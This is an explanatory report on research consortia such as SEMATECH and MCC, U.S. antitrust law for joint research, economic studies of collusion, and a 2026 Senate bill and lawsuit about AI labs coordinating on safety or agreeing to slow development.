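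Engineers looked for a machine's weak points by running tens of thousands of wafers through the same few steps until it failed. They looked for the cause, designed a repair and began again. They also ran wafers through the full production sequence to see how the machine worked alongside others. SEMATECH combined these long runs with statistically designed experiments, which vary several settings together to find the best combination. Members could adopt the same procedure when they bought a machine, so they spent less time getting the machine ready for production.

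The Austin line was too small to prove that a machine could handle high-volume production, so members installed some machines in their own factories. SEMATECH also held meetings where members told a supplier what they thought of a particular machine. Participants said suppliers found it harder to dismiss a complaint when many customers made it together.

Most of these tests dealt with reliability, but a chip maker also needs to know what a machine will cost over its working life. SEMATECH developed a standard cost-of-ownership model that takes account of the purchase price, operating costs and wafer yields. In simplified form,

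cost per good wafer = (purchase price + operating costs + value of ruined wafers) / number of good wafers

The table works through a made-up choice between two machines. Each processes 500,000 wafers over five years, and each ruined wafer wastes $500 of earlier work.

| | Cheaper machine | More expensive machine |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Operating costs | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
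| Wafers ruined | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Value of ruined wafers | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Total cost | $4.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Cost per good wafer | $9.09 | $7.54 |

A machine with a higher price can cost less to own if it ruins fewer wafers. Texas Instruments found that defective wafers often cost far more than buying and running the machine, according to GAO's *Federal Research: SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). By then at least eight SEMATECH members had adopted the cost-of-ownership model, and more than a hundred suppliers had asked for the software. The model gave buyers and suppliers a common way to compare machines, and each chip maker could enter its own figures without sharing them.

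### Common specifications and the roadmap

Suppliers also lost time and money because each customer wanted something different. Silicon Valley Group, an equipment maker, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once for its Series 90 track, a machine that coats wafers with light-sensitive material. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems by need, and the top ten became the standard model. GAO reported that this shortened development by nine months.

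One customer could hardly have set such a standard, but SEMATECH's members had about 80 percent of American chip-making capacity. The same approach later worked internationally. When the industry moved to 200-millimetre wafers, suppliers had to cope with ten different systems for carrying them around a factory. Ham and colleagues found that for 300-millimetre wafers, chip makers in an American-led consortium and a Japanese one agreed to accept only two.

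Standards were harder to set in computer-integrated manufacturing, where software coordinates the machines in a factory. Three members were dissatisfied with SEMATECH's first efforts, which included a guide to the general concepts. One of the three liked a later project more, which made suppliers' products work together and installed complete control systems at two members' sites.

Suppliers also needed to know when customers would want a new machine. A chip maker chooses most of the equipment for a new generation of chips at about the same time, so a supplier that is a year late may have to wait for the following generation. SEMATECH therefore timed its second and third phases to match chip makers' purchasing cycles. By early 1990 the leading memory producers had probably already chosen their equipment for 0.5-micron chips, so Mayer thought American suppliers had their best opportunity in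 equipment for 0.35-micron chips.

In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association extended this planning to the whole industry with its national technology roadmap. For each coming generation of chips, the roadmap set out what machines, materials and processes would have to achieve, and by when. Suppliers could use it to see what customers would need, and researchers to see which problems were still unsolved. Members could agree on these targets without telling one another how they planned to meet them.

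A shared timetable can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. Moore said some suppliers criticized SEMATECH for starting the move to 300-millimetre wafers too early. They had paid to develop the new machines before chip makers were ready to buy them.

### GCA and Silicon Valley Group

SEMATECH made its largest bet on lithography, spending $145 million between 1988 and 1992, mostly with GCA and Silicon Valley Group. GCA, which had lost its lead in steppers to Nikon, belonged to General Signal. Silicon Valley Group had taken over the optical lithography business of Perkin-Elmer, once the world's largest seller of chip-making equipment. Nikon had tried to buy that business before American firms, including IBM, put together a rival offer.

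GCA needed customers as much as better technology, because its relations with American chip makers had almost ended. In 1990 SEMATECH planned to buy 15 to 20 GCA steppers for $24 million to $32 million and place them with at least five members. The members would run the steppers on their production lines, compare them with foreign models and help improve them. They could then buy them at a reduced price. GCA would get revenue, technical advice and a chance to win its customers back.

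GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found that two projects with SEMATECH's main American suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group, were behind schedule, and it raised doubts about the companies' prospects. In July 1992, GAO reported that both companies had introduced machines that closed the technical gap with Japan. Digital Equipment had chosen GCA steppers for a new factory, and at least two other members had bought a more advanced model. That June, Silicon Valley Group had unveiled the Micrascan II, which could print 0.35-micron circuits.

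Neither company regained a leading place in the market. General Signal closed GCA in 1993 after failing to find a buyer. Silicon Valley Group survived as a smaller competitor until the Dutch company ASML bought it in 2001.

SEMATECH could help suppliers build competitive machines, but it could not make its members buy many of them. By 1991 Japanese firms had more than 80 percent of the world market for steppers, and a factory that already used their machines would have had to requalify its processes to switch. Mayer noticed in 1989 that top executives accepted the need to support American suppliers, but many of their purchasing officers and factory managers did not act on it. In August 1989 Texas Instruments, a SEMATECH member, reportedly gave Canon a $105 million stepper contract.

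The failure at GCA does not mean the whole equipment programme failed, since lithography was among the hardest markets to recover. Members also praised SEMATECH's work on etching machines with Applied Materials and Lam Research, which had started in a stronger position. But the GCA case does suggest that a consortium should ask for firm purchase commitments before it spends heavily to rescue a supplier.

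### What SEMATECH left out

SEMATECH's members kept some subjects out of the consortium because they competed on them, and left out others because they lacked the money.

| Left out | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Design of members' chips | Members sold competing products |
| Sale of chips | The charter forbade it |
| Prices and customers | Each member set its own prices and found its own customers |
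| Most of members' own process data | It gave them an advantage in cost and quality |
| High-volume production | SEMATECH could not afford it without selling chips |
| Testing, assembly and packaging of finished chips | SEMATECH moved the money to equipment suppliers |

A larger budget could have restored work that SEMATECH dropped for lack of money, but it would not have persuaded AT&T to release its process data. Anyone planning a consortium needs to know whether a subject is left out for lack of money or lack of trust, because members may find it more polite to say that it is too expensive.

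The omissions also limited what SEMATECH could achieve. Mayer warned that it could meet every research goal on schedule and still not restore American leadership, because it worked on only one part of chip making and could not ensure that members used the results.

### U.S. Memories

While SEMATECH was giving up the idea of a full production line, some of its members tried to build one elsewhere. In 1989 seven of them backed U.S. Memories, a proposed joint producer of DRAMs. Four were chip makers (Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic and National Semiconductor) and three were computer makers (Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and IBM).

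The companies backing U.S. Memories wanted a supply of memory chips that Japanese producers did not control. They planned for the venture to license IBM's four-megabit design and supply 4 to 5 percent of the world market by 1992. They hoped to raise $500 million from shareholders and borrow another $500 million.

U.S. Memories needed more computer makers to invest, but few would. Sun Microsystems, Tandem, Unisys, AT&T and NCR all stayed out. So did Texas Instruments, Motorola and Micron, which made memory chips and would have had to compete with it. Meanwhile, the price of a one-megabit DRAM fell from $14 to $7 between July and December 1989. U.S. Memories gave up in January 1990, after seven months.

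Mayer thought it hasty to blame short-sighted American management, as some observers did, because the strategic reasons for joining had also weakened. Several American firms were returning to the memory market or expanding in it, and new factories in Korea and Europe made it harder for Japanese producers to control supply. A computer maker that still wanted an independent source could help pay for an existing chip maker's factory. Even IBM, the most enthusiastic backer, had licensed its design to Micron.

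At least five SEMATECH members that were willing to do research with their rivals refused to join them in producing memory chips through U.S. Memories. Money was part of the reason, since the government paid half of SEMATECH's costs and a member could join for as little as $1 million a year. Unlike SEMATECH's members, investors in U.S. Memories also had to predict memory prices, decide how much they would buy from the new company, and accept that it would take sales from some of their existing suppliers. If DRAM prices had stayed high, U.S. Memories might have found enough investors, though it would still have competed with three members of SEMATECH.

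### A working test for precompetitive research

Mayer's rule that joint research should be neither too near the finished product nor too far from it is sound but hard to apply to a particular project. The experience of the two consortia suggests four more specific questions:

- **Can members do the work without giving up knowledge that they compete on?** AT&T's memory chip failed this test, but the test chips from Hewlett-Packard passed.
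- **Will members still have something to compete on once they all have the result?** Chip makers with the same etching machine still differed in their designs, processes and prices. Partners in U.S. Memories would have been selling the same chip.
- **Has someone at the member companies agreed to use the result?** MCC's LISP software was safe for rivals to share, but none of them wanted it. GCA had a few buyers and needed many more.
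- **Would any member do the work alone?** If one would, the others may be paying for something that they could soon buy, as happened with MCC's chip-design software.

Companies may not answer the first question accurately, because they tend to overestimate how much of their knowledge is unique. Once SEMATECH's members began to talk, many found they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. A consortium can therefore start with subjects everyone agrees are safe and let members discover what else they have in common.

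What chip makers choose to do together also changes as technology becomes more expensive. Intel led the industry's move to 150-millimetre wafers, and IBM led the move to 200 millimetres. Each subsidized suppliers to get the new machines first, and each found that the head start was worth less than it had cost. The tools for 200-millimetre wafers had cost roughly $1 billion to develop, and those for 300-millimetre wafers seemed likely to cost more than $10 billion. No company wanted to lead again, so the chip makers set the 300-millimetre standards together.

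## Getting antitrust protection and checking whether it was abused

Even before 1984, American law did not forbid competitors to do research together, but companies worried about how a court would judge a particular venture and how much they would owe if they lost. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

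Joint research normally came under the rule of reason, and the Justice Department told companies so in a 1980 guide. But the guide did not bind private plaintiffs, who could sue for treble damages, or three times their proven loss. A winning plaintiff could also collect the whole sum from any one member of a venture. A company that could save a few million dollars by joining a consortium might decide that the savings did not justify even a small chance of that liability.

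Worried lawyers could also cite a case in which the government had accused a whole industry of using joint research to hold back a technology.

### The smog case

By the early 1950s it was clear that cars were a main source of smog. On July 1, 1955, American carmakers responded by agreeing to share their patents on pollution-control devices and exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association. The federal government encouraged this kind of cooperation. But according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a federal judge's ruling in later private lawsuits, the carmakers also agreed not to publish their findings or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented.

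This veto mattered because car buyers had little reason to pay extra for cleaner exhaust, since one buyer's device makes almost no difference to the air that buyer breathes. A carmaker that fitted the devices before its rivals did would have raised its prices for little gain in sales, and would have shown regulators that the others could fit them too. The companies could all save money as long as none of them went first.

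In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying outsiders' patents on such controls. A grand jury had examined the evidence for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). The department therefore brought a civil suit, seeking an order against future misconduct rather than damages.

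The government's main example was the "blow-by" connection, which feeds unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. TIME reported that the part cost buyers $5 to $10 and came on all cars starting with the 1963 models. The government alleged that the companies could have fitted it a year earlier and had agreed not to. It also accused executives of lying when they said it was "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. The companies did fit them, and the government claimed they did so only because firms outside the industry had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would inhibit the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

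The two sides negotiated for eight months and settled in October 1969. The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the summary printed with Curtis (1981), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*. Before the settlement, several states, counties and cities tried to join the case because they wanted a trial or an admission of guilt, either of which would have helped them win treble damages. The court refused to let them join because the carmakers would not have settled on those terms.

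The private lawsuits also failed. An appeals court rejected claims for damages in 1973, and Real then dismissed more than 30 cases whose plaintiffs wanted the carmakers to fit devices to cars already on the road. Real reasoned that antitrust law protects competition, while smog was a public nuisance that needed a different legal remedy.

No court decided whether the carmakers had delayed anything. Judge Real assumed they had agreed to delay only so that he could settle the legal question, and the plaintiffs had dropped any attempt to prove a specific delay. He also wrote that the agreement to share patents was not illegal in itself. The case is a warning about agreements to delay, but it does not show that joint research was unlawful.

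A later version of the decree makes the same distinction. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California prohibits agreements to delay the installation of pollution controls, but expressly permits "otherwise lawful" agreements for joint research and development. The Justice Department and the carmakers had first tried to relax the decree in 1981 without asking for public comment, and Judge Curtis stopped them after the Center for Auto Safety objected. Their second attempt followed the proper procedure, and the court entered the modified judgment on November 19, 1982, a few weeks before the Justice Department gave MCC its informal go-ahead.

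### MCC before the Act

The go-ahead reflected the department's view of MCC's plan at the time. Competitors, customers and suppliers could still sue the members, and a later administration might have taken a different view. MCC's backers went ahead without waiting for Congress to reduce these risks, and Inman had been running the consortium for 21 months when the National Cooperative Research Act became law on October 11, 1984.

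MCC was founded in 1982 and was one of the first ventures to register under the 1984 Act. The National Academy of Sciences mistakenly called it one of the first ventures formed under the Act, though it gave the 1982 date on the next page. The Act changed how a court would judge a research venture and how much its members could lose, but anyone who could sue a venture before the Act could still sue it afterwards. *US firms see competitive edge in `co-op' approach to costly R&D*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor, recalled that sceptics had expected antitrust enforcers to stop MCC. It also described the new law as protecting participants from antitrust actions, which is too strong.

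In 1983, the Reagan administration proposed a broader bill that would also have eased the rules on patent licensing. Congress passed only the part on joint research.

### How the 1984 Act works

A venture first has to fall within the Act's definition, which covers joint work to study a scientific question, develop basic engineering techniques, build and test prototypes, or collect and exchange research information. It may also own laboratories, apply for patents and license its results.

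If a research venture qualifies under the Act, a court must judge it under the rule of reason. This part of the Act applies even if the members do not register. The court has to consider competition in research as well as in products, so a venture could break the law by ending most of an industry's independent research, even if its members still competed hard for customers.

The members can also limit the damages they might have to pay if they notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. They must name all the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, its official journal, but does not approve the venture or promise not to challenge it. Ventures that existed before the Act had 90 days from the date it became law, and MCC filed on December 21, 1984,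 19 days before the deadline.

After this filing, a plaintiff who proves a violation can recover only actual losses, interest and legal fees. The limit also covers claims under state antitrust law. It applies only to conduct within the scope of the notice, so a venture that registers research on chip packaging gets no protection for a later software project unless it files again.

The table assumes that a venture's illegal conduct cost its customers $50 million four years before the judgment, that simple interest is 5 percent a year, and that legal fees are $5 million.

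| | Venture did not file | Venture filed |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $150 million | $50 million |
| Interest before judgment | usually none | $10 million |
| Plaintiffs' legal fees | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $155 million | $65 million |

Filing saves the members $90 million in this example and makes weak lawsuits less attractive. A plaintiff with a one-in-five chance of winning could expect $30 million (a fifth of $150 million) from a venture that had not filed, compared with $12 million from one that had.

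The 1984 Act's rule on legal fees also discourages weak claims. Under ordinary antitrust law, a losing defendant pays the plaintiff's fees, but a losing plaintiff does not pay the defendant's. The Act lets a winning defendant recover its fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

Some conduct gets no help from the Act even when the members of a genuine research venture engage in it:

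- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the research does not reasonably require;
- restricting how members market or supply their products, which bears on complaints that firms outside SEMATECH made about access to new equipment;
- restricting members' other research, or the licensing of inventions made outside the venture, beyond what is needed to protect the secrets that members contribute.

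Excluded conduct is judged under ordinary antitrust law. The exclusion itself does not make the conduct illegal, but a court may condemn it per se and award treble damages. The third exclusion applies when a consortium tells its members to stop their own competing research, unless it does so to protect shared secrets.

Congress has extended the Act twice. In 1993 it added joint production and renamed the law the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A production venture gets the limit on damages only if its main factories are in the United States and any foreign owner comes from a country that treats American firms fairly in such ventures. The change came three years after U.S. Memories failed, but antitrust risk hadn't been the reason investors stayed away from that venture.

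The 2004 extension covers organizations that develop voluntary standards through an open process with a right of appeal. It protects the organization but not the companies that take part, a gap that the standards body planned by AI labs would have to consider.

### What a filing reveals

MCC had to file again whenever its membership changed, so its notices are a public record of who was working with whom. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1999) reports that Texas Instruments had become a shareholder and that four organizations, including Nationsbank, had declined to rejoin. It also lists new participants in individual projects, including Motorola and Nokia, which competed in mobile phones and had both joined two projects, one on low-cost portable devices and the other on "visual prototyping".

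A competitor or customer could learn from this notice which rivals were cooperating and roughly on what. But it included no budgets, results or terms, and nobody could tell from it whether the participants also discussed prices. MCC filed the information in March 1998, and the department didn't publish it until eleven months later.

Filings began quickly, and the Justice Department had recorded more than 30 cooperative projects by September 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor. New registrations peaked at a little over 100 in 1995 and fell to about 30 in 1998, according to the National Science Board.

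These figures are a poor measure of what the Act achieved. Some early filings came from ventures that already existed, including MCC, and other companies may have registered projects they would have started anyway. The National Academy of Sciences wrote only that people "generally assumed" the law had encouraged private consortia. The filings have been more useful to economists studying whether registered ventures helped their members collude.

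### Did research ventures help rivals collude?

A research joint venture gives managers from competing companies a good reason to meet, and they can use the meetings to talk about prices. It also gives them some information about each other's costs, and can help them enforce a secret price agreement because they can threaten to shut out anyone who breaks it. Such agreements are hard to observe, so two teams of economists looked for indirect signs.

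In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Eric Helland and Michelle Sovinsky used a change in cartel policy to test whether companies joined research ventures to collude. In August 1993 the Justice Department expanded its leniency policy so that the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began would automatically escape criminal prosecution. This made cartels riskier, because each member had more reason to fear that another would confess, but it didn't change the value of sharing research. If companies joined ventures only for the research, the new policy should not have affected how many joined.

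Helland and Sovinsky used data on the ventures registered between 1986 and 2001 and on companies' finances to estimate how likely each company was to join a venture. In a working-paper version, the policy lowered the probability of joining by an average of 34 percent among telecommunications firms, 33 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, and 27 percent among oil refiners. They concluded that the results were consistent with some ventures being used to collude.

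Honest companies might also have become more cautious about meeting their competitors once the government was paying more attention to cartels, so the result does not mean that a third of computer and chip ventures were cartels. The policy took effect nationwide at once, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes in the mid-1990s, even with statistical controls. One such change was the extension of the Act to production two months earlier, though that should have made ventures more attractive. The total number of new ventures kept rising until 1995, so the drop appears only after adjusting for the characteristics of companies and ventures.

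*Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), by Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts, treats a fall in the market share of a research venture's members as a sign of collusion. If a venture lowers its members' costs and they keep competing, they should win customers from outsiders. If the members collude, they will restrict their output to raise prices, and outsiders will pick up some of the sales.

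A made-up market with three identical firms shows how the test works. Each unit costs $8 to make, and the price in dollars is 20 minus the total number of units sold. Two of the firms form a venture and the third stays out.

| | Venture members' combined share | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No venture | 67% | $11.00 |
| Venture cuts members' costs by $2; members compete | 80% | $10.00 |
| No cost saving; members collude | 50% | $12.00 |
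| Venture cuts members' costs by $2; members collude | 62% | $11.33 |
| Venture cuts members' costs by $4; members collude | 71% | $10.67 |

In this market the members' share falls below 67 percent exactly when the price rises above $11, so a falling share also shows that customers are worse off than they would be without the venture. But the test misses the collusion in the last row, because the cost saving is large enough to raise the members' share. Customers in that case pay less than they would without the venture, but the price would have been only $9 if the members had competed.

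Duso and colleagues applied this idea to ventures registered under the Act, adjusting for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They found that ventures between firms that did not compete raised efficiency, but they found signs of collusion where large networks linked direct competitors. These networks form when the same companies belong to several ventures at once. Market share is an imperfect measure because it depends on how the researcher defines the market, and a company can lose sales for many reasons besides collusion. Neither study identified a particular venture that fixed prices.

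The two studies do suggest watching the same kind of venture. Their findings make SEMATECH's shift towards working with suppliers look safer than its original plan for competitors to develop production methods together. But six of SEMATECH's founding companies had also been early members of MCC, so competitors in the computer and chip industries met in more than one consortium. Someone checking on a consortium should ask what its members do there and which other bodies they share.

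### What the 2026 bill would add

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 to give AI companies an antitrust exemption. One of their concerns was distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of another company's model. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of the bill by Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Developers who share information about such accounts could catch them sooner.

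The Office of Senator Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill as a way to share threat information and coordinate defences. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), would also give an antitrust exemption to agreements to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI. To qualify, an agreement would have to be made solely to reduce certain security risks, and the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand. The risks include theft by a hostile country, help with making weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over an AI system.

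| | 1984 Act | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Joint research, and later joint production and standards bodies | Sharing information or assistance on AI security risks; agreements to delay or limit AI because of them |
| Legal effect | Rule of reason, and single damages after filing | No violation at all, if the companies prove their defence |
| Notice | Within 90 days after the agreement, for the limit on damages | None for sharing; before the restriction starts for delays |
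| Public record | Names and general purpose in the Federal Register | Notices stay secret |
| Burden of proof | Mostly on the plaintiff | On the companies, to show good faith and an exclusive security purpose |
| Power of the Attorney General | Can sue as before | Can seek an injunction if the defence fails, or if the conduct would probably increase security risks overall |

S. 5105 offers more protection than the 1984 Act, but that protection is less certain. Under the 1984 Act, a venture that files properly knows in advance that its damages will be limited. Under S. 5105, companies could find out only in court whether a judge or jury accepted that safety was their sole purpose, after plaintiffs had searched their internal messages for commercial motives. A lab that had fallen behind would probably welcome a pause by the leader for reasons besides safety. If the defence failed, the companies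 would owe treble damages. Congress could reduce this risk by adding the 1984 limit on damages for companies that file a notice and act within it.

Keeping the notices secret also removes a safeguard. There is a good case for hiding the details of a security flaw, but customers have a strong interest in knowing that the companies they buy from have agreed to slow down. The bill's list of forbidden conduct, which includes price-fixing and dividing up markets, applies only to information sharing. The clause on delays relies on the exclusive-purpose requirement to prevent such conduct.

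### An agreement to slow down

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California on September 18, 2026. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the complaint places most of the coordination on September 12. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of the other companies responded in agreement. The plaintiffs subscribe to the companies' AI products and claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They want treble damages and an injunction.

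The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work did not have to wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

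Two labs that do joint research, for example to develop a test for dangerous behaviour, gain a new tool and can each still release their next model whenever they like. If they instead agree to slow down, so that neither releases a model before next summer, they take away choices their customers would otherwise have had. An antitrust lawyer would call this an output restriction, which courts usually condemn per se when competitors agree to it.

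The 1984 Act would do little to protect such an agreement, even if it were called a research consortium, because the Act doesn't cover restrictions on members' products or most restrictions on their other research. The modified smog decree similarly allows carmakers to develop a device together but forbids them to agree on when to install it.

The labs could argue that a short pause is part of a joint research project. Courts may judge a restriction under the rule of reason if a legitimate collaboration reasonably needs it. For example, labs might need to hold back one model for a few weeks while they test it together. An agreement to slow the whole field would be much harder to defend this way.

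Antitrust risk also depends on the form of the agreement. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) saw little risk if each lab decides for itself to pause, because Section 1 requires an agreement. The risk is higher if the labs sign separate contracts with a common auditor, who tests their models and triggers pauses, and highest if they make a formal commitment to one another. The terms that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, are also the best evidence that the labs agreed.

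Safety may not be a sufficient defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thought courts might be more sympathetic to a carefully monitored AI pause, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before a court had ruled on the question.

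The *Buist* plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Four executives can all say that slowing down would be wise without promising one another anything, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs would also have to put a value on improvements that never arrived. The harm they claim fits antitrust law better than the harm in the smog litigation, where states and cities wanted cleaner air. The *Buist* plaintiffs say they received a worse product for their money, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

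### Whether AI labs need an exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty already discourages useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, pointed out that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter a company even if it would probably win. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allowed. Google, several AI safety groups and the Heritage Foundation backed the Schiff-Banks bill. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued for the bill on the grounds that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

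AI labs have cooperated in some ways without an antitrust exemption. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year. These examples weaken the claim that antitrust law prevents labs from working on safety together. However, they do not show how much more the labs would have done if they had been less worried about antitrust liability, and neither involved a promise to delay a product.

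Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Several preferred guidance that the antitrust agencies could change as the technology developed. One noted that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition. Another objected to letting agencies weigh competition against safety, saying they have no expertise in judging safety and might next have to consider many other social goals. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

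The smog case supports the sceptics on one point. The carmakers knew far more than the public about which devices were ready, so outsiders could not easily check a claim that something was technologically impossible. AI labs have a similar advantage when they say a model is too dangerous to release. If an exemption relies on the labs' account of the danger, somebody outside the companies would need to test that account, but S. 5105 requires only that the labs send a notice.

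A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. But like the go-ahead for MCC, the letter does not bind private plaintiffs, such as those who brought *Buist*. In 2024 the antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into whether to replace them.

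A law requiring labs to stop at a certain level of danger would avoid most of the antitrust problem, as Felstead noted, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Congress or a regulator would then decide when to slow down, instead of the companies that profit or lose from the decision. Such a law would be hard to pass, since President Trump has rejected the industry's calls for regulation.

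The need for new law therefore depends on what the labs want to do. For joint safety research, they can already file under the 1984 Act and ask for a business review letter, and a full exemption would probably add little. The case for an exemption is stronger when companies need to exchange warnings about attacks within hours, since they can't wait for a lawyer to review each message. The case is weakest for an agreement to slow development, where customers have the most to lose and the companies' motives are hardest to check.

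Neither the bill nor the lawsuit has settled the matter. S. 5105 has not become law, and its House companion, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee after its introduction in July. As of early December, *Buist* had been filed less than three months earlier, too recently for a trial to have tested its claims. Until Congress or a court acts, labs that agree with one another to slow down risk treble damages.

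## Setting up governance, money, staff and the return of results

Once rivals have chosen a subject and reduced their legal risk, they have to decide who owns the consortium, controls its plans, pays for it and does the research, and who may use the results. MCC and SEMATECH differed on most of these points.

| | MCC | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | For-profit company whose members held its shares | Non-profit corporation |
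| Money | Members bought shares, then subscribed to the projects they wanted | Members paid dues based on their chip sales, and the Defense Department matched them |
| Control of research plans | Largely the companies that subscribed to each project | A board and technical committees drawn mainly from member companies |
| Researchers | Mostly people from outside the member companies | Direct employees and engineers on loan from members |
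| First use of results | Paying members, for three years | All members |

### Shares and subscriptions at MCC

According to Texas Monthly, MCC charged its founding companies $500,000 to join, briefly raised the price to $1 million, and later cut it to $250,000. A higher price makes latecomers pay something for the risk that the founders took. MCC probably made the later cut because it needed new members.

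Other companies could become associates for $25,000 a year. At first, associates received limited information about MCC's work and could not take part in it. In 1988 MCC began letting non-members join research projects alongside members, and in 1993 it cut the associates' fee to $5,000 for small businesses and $2,500 for universities. MCC also began bidding for government contracts, which supplied almost 40 percent of its budget by the mid-1990s. These changes brought in money, but they gave companies less reason to buy shares.

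Shareholders had representatives on MCC's board, but a company probably had more influence over the research through its subscriptions, because it could stop paying for a programme it disliked. The members therefore did not have to agree on a single plan.

Paying members could use the results three years before other companies, which discouraged free riding. But this lead was valuable only if a member could turn a result into a product within those three years. A member that took two years had one year of advantage left, and a member that never started got nothing for its money.

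### Why members left MCC's results unused

MCC's founders expected that getting results back to the members would be their hardest problem. They planned for each member to lend researchers to MCC for several years. When the researchers returned to their companies, they would bring the new technology and explain it to their colleagues.

The plan failed because members would not part with their best researchers. Inman complained that they offered only the people they could spare, so he stalled, rejected candidates and finally hired 90 percent of the researchers from outside. This probably gave MCC better researchers, but it lost the people who would have taken its results back to the member companies.

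Some of the new researchers came from universities and did not know how the industry worked. They had little contact with the engineers who might use their results, and members were already reluctant to describe their problems in detail. Even when a project succeeded, several things had to happen before a member could sell a product based on it:

1. Someone had to read MCC's report. Many reports sat on a shelf or went to junior employees with little access to senior managers.
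2. The member had to send the right person to Austin. Laszlo Belady, who ran MCC's software division, thought this should be a development engineer. Members often sent a researcher instead, who saw MCC as a competitor for the same budget.
3. An interested employee needed time and money to follow up the idea. David Gibson, co-author of a book on MCC, described one in Dallas who couldn't get the travel money for two days in Austin.
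4. A long chain of managers had to approve the idea, and few people at the member companies were willing to champion something that came from MCC.
5. The member had to pay again to turn a prototype into a product.

A result could fail at any of these steps. If each step had a 70 percent chance of success, only about one result in six would reach the market. NCR improved its chances by regularly sending visiting scientists to look for technology it could use, but few other members did the same.

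Some MCC researchers eventually took their results elsewhere. Katherine Hammer had developed software that moves data between databases, but none of the companies that sponsored the work wanted to sell it. In 1990 she became president of a new company, Evolutionary Technologies, which made $3.5 million in its first full year of sales and twice as much in its second. Her success suggests that at least some of MCC's unused research had commercial value.

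Craig Fields, who succeeded Grant Dove as head of MCC, made such spin-offs a policy. Members had the first chance to pay for developing a result further, and if they declined, outside investors could. In September 1992 MCC set up a subsidiary, MCC Ventures, to commercialize its own research and that of outside companies. Fields also gave many employees shares in the new companies. The policy put neglected research to use, but researchers began to think about their own companies instead of the members' needs.

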